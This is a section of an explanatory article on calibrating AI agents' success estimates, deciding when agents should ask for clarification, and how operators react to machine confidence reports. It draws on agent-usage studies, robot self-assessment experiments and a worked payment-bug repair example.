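The right response to a low estimate depends on the reason for it, which the estimate alone doesn't show. An agent might give itself a 50 percent chance of success because the request is unclear, because its results vary between attempts, or because it knows little about the system.

| Source of doubt | Sign of it in the payment case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The report doesn't say whether to refund past double charges | Ask the person who wants the repair |
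| Variable execution | The same instructions sometimes produce a working patch | Run several attempts on a copy and test each |
| Missing access or information | The agent can't read the bank's records of late confirmations | Supply them or change the task |
| Weak forecast | Nobody has checked the agent's estimates on similar jobs | Give it to a person or a better-tested agent, or run a trial |

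*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* describes a text-only method for detecting the first source. At each step, the agent gives one number for its confidence in its next action and another for how much of the request is missing. If the second number reaches a set level, the software makes the agent ask the user instead of acting.

Matsnev, the paper's author, tested the method on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing necessary details from half of them. He scored the agent's decisions to ask with F1, the measure that Yang and colleagues used for decisions to delegate. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1, the method's F1 on the household tasks was 73 percent higher than that of a prompt asking for a single confidence figure, and 36 percent higher than that of a version that also showed the agent its past confidence. An agent that asked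 about every task would score 0.67, because half of the requests were unclear, so a useful method has to beat that figure as well as other prompts.

In real work, an agent may discover a gap in a request only after reading some of the code. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests this with software and database tasks in which missing or contradictory information emerges during the work. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it reached with full information. Some models held wrong beliefs without noticing a gap, some noticed their uncertainty but still made the error, and some asked broad questions that didn't help. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for good questions during training improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

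Repeated runs help only if the outcome varies between runs. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of a company's repairs. If every repair has a 50 percent chance of success on each run, five independent runs give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. If the agent always succeeds at half of the repairs and always fails at the rest, five runs still solve only half. A single estimate of 50 percent fits both cases, but the team can distinguish them by running a few past repairs several times each.

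An agent facing unfamiliar work can ask a person whether it is competent to do it. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that compares its camera image with places it has already seen. If the place looks new, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. In a demonstration on recorded images from an office building, the robot asked once in a corridor, where it could detect people well, and once in a laboratory, where furniture hid them. On a second pass, it used the stored answers and didn't ask again. The coding agent's software could similarly compare each job with the team's record and ask for a human decision when it finds no similar job. However, jobs that look alike can differ in difficulty, as payment faults with and without a late confirmation do.

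### How often agents stop to ask

Records of real use show that agents do ask questions, but not whether they ask at the right moments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons. The five most common were:

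| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops concerned a preference, a missing fact or a permission, which a person can often supply quickly, and few were about whether the agent would succeed. Anthropic cautions that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions, and that product features may have prompted some of the stops.

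*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. The paper reports that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in 45.7 percent, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The two studies can both be right, because an agent that asked in 6 percent of turns would ask rarely but still more often than these users interrupted. The developers were early adopters who had installed logging software, so their habits may not be typical.

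In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents translating six programs raised 125 problems, and a person had to handle 29 of them. A separate agent acting for the user resolved the other 96, such as temporary connection errors. Each of the 29 took the person about five minutes, or roughly two and a half hours in total. In ten of them, the person only explained what the task required, for example that every test had to pass. A fuller description at the start might have prevented some of those ten.

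Some products already use an agent's stated confidence to decide when it should ask the user questions. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, rates its confidence at the start of a session, after it makes a plan and when it answers questions about the code. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks the user for more information. Cognition reports that sessions rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to end with the user merging the code. This suggests that the ratings partly distinguish sessions that will succeed from those that won't, although users sometimes merge faulty code. To set a threshold, an operator would need the actual merge rates, because the same ratio could mean 90 percent against 45 or 20 percent against 10.

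### How people respond to a machine's estimate

An estimate can improve a decision only if the operator uses it sensibly, and the most direct evidence on whether operators do comes from robotics. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed recruited 155 people online for *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters that ended the task and debris that could throw the robot off course. They could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself or abort.

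The estimate came from a framework called *factorized machine self-confidence*, which divides a robot's confidence into five factors: how well it understands the task, the quality of its model of the world, whether that model is valid in the current situation, the outcome it expects, and its past experience. The experiment used only the expected outcome. Before each task, the robot simulated the route 100 times and compared the results with a minimum standard. It then reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

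Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot failed, 3 if they aborted and 0.1 for each move they drove by hand. Aborting therefore left them with 2 points, and letting the robot drive all the way would earn more than that on average only if its chance of success was above 40 percent. Driving 30 moves by hand would also have left 2 points, if the participant avoided the craters.

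Some participants saw reports based on the simulations, and others saw reports chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report. The simulation-based reports significantly reduced failures compared with no report, with a moderate effect size (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.22). Part of the reduction may have come from people giving up, because they also aborted more often when they saw a report.

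The reports affected what people did more than what they said. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues calculated

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (all moves),

which is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. People took over more when the report was "bad" or "very bad". They tended to do this even when the reports were random, so an inaccurate estimate can steer an operator as easily as an accurate one. The tasks were short and the participants weren't trained operators, who might learn to ignore a robot that is often wrong.

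Evidence about language models also supports this, though less directly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people's beliefs about an AI system had more influence on what they delegated than their confidence in their own ability. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, people who were more confident in themselves delegated less. An inflated success estimate could therefore lead people to delegate work they would have done better themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study of 248 people who used a language-model agent for everyday tasks, including online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well users' trust matched the agent's performance. This is a reason to show operators the agent's plan as well as its success estimate.

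Robots that can discuss a task could give operators more information than a single report at the start. The dancing robot that Frasca and colleagues built estimates its chance of success before a task and updates the estimate afterwards. During the task, it checks that the required conditions still hold and records the state of each step, which it can use to explain a failure. The researchers demonstrated the system but did not test whether it helped anyone make better decisions.

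The demonstration also shows that a sensible procedure can produce an inaccurate estimate. The robot estimates its chance of completing a new action by multiplying the success probabilities of the action's steps, and it assumes 50 percent for any basic step it has never tried. It would therefore give a dance of seven untried steps a 0.5⁷ chance of success, or less than 1 percent. If each step actually worked 95 percent of the time, the dance would succeed 70 percent of the time. The robot's estimates for new work would then be far too low, whereas most coding agents' estimates are too high, so an operator has to learn how each system's estimates tend to err.

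### The payment repair from start to finish

The engineering team first defines success as a patch that stops the double charge in a set of tests, including ones with late bank confirmations. The agent won't see some of those tests. It will work on a copy of the system with outgoing email switched off, because it has reported that the test script may send messages.

The team then asks four questions before any work starts, in the same words it uses for every job:

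1. Is anything in this request missing, unclear or contradictory?
2. Does anything make the task impossible with your present access?
3. What is the probability that your patch will pass all the tests, including ones you can't see, within one hour, and within four?
4. What is most likely to go wrong?

In reply to the first question, the agent asks whether it should also refund customers whom the system has already charged twice. The finance department says no, because it will handle those refunds itself. The agent sees no obstacle and estimates a 35 percent chance of finishing within one hour and an 80 percent chance within four. It names a possible delay in the bank's test service as the main risk.

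The team adjusts the agent's 80 percent estimate using its past results. The agent succeeded on 22 of 40 earlier repairs for which it gave estimates between 75 and 85 percent, so the team treats the new estimate as 55 percent. This is below the 90 percent needed to release the patch without checks, but above the 46 percent needed to release it with tests and review. The expected value with tests and review is 0.55 × $600 − 0.45 × $327 − $100, or about $83.

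With only 40 past jobs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 71 percent. At the low end the team would lose about $75 on average, and at the high end it would gain about $231. None of the 40 jobs involved a late confirmation, so the range may be too narrow. The team accepts the risk because the work stays on a copy and the possible loss is small. It allows four hours instead of the usual one and sets the two-hour checkpoint.

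After 90 minutes, the agent has a test that reproduces the double charge, so the team lets it continue. After three hours, the agent submits a patch and estimates a 95 percent chance that it is correct. The team records the estimate but reviews the patch anyway. They ask the agent which tests it changed and what it couldn't check, then compare its answer with the log.

The patch fails the hidden tests because the system still charges twice if the confirmation arrives after a restart. The team records a failure, even though the patch handles every other case. Because the agent had an hour left and the team now knows exactly what is wrong, the team treats the correction as a new task and asks the agent for a new estimate. The agent estimates a 90 percent chance of success, and its second patch passes the hidden tests and the review.

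| What the team records | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version, tools and time limit | Same version, copy of the system, four hours | Same version, copy of the system, one hour |
| Estimate before the work | 80% | 90% |
| Estimate for the finished patch | 95% | 93% |
| Questions the agent asked | One, about refunds | None |
| Result in hidden tests and review | Failed after a restart | Passed |
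| Result on live accounts | Not released | Check after one month |

With the first patch counted, the agent's record for estimates near 80 percent is 22 successes in 41 jobs, or 54 percent. The team logs the second patch in a separate record of corrections, because the agent had a precise description of the remaining fault and the job was easier. The team also adds a payment test with a restart during a late confirmation, and schedules a search of the live accounts for double charges.
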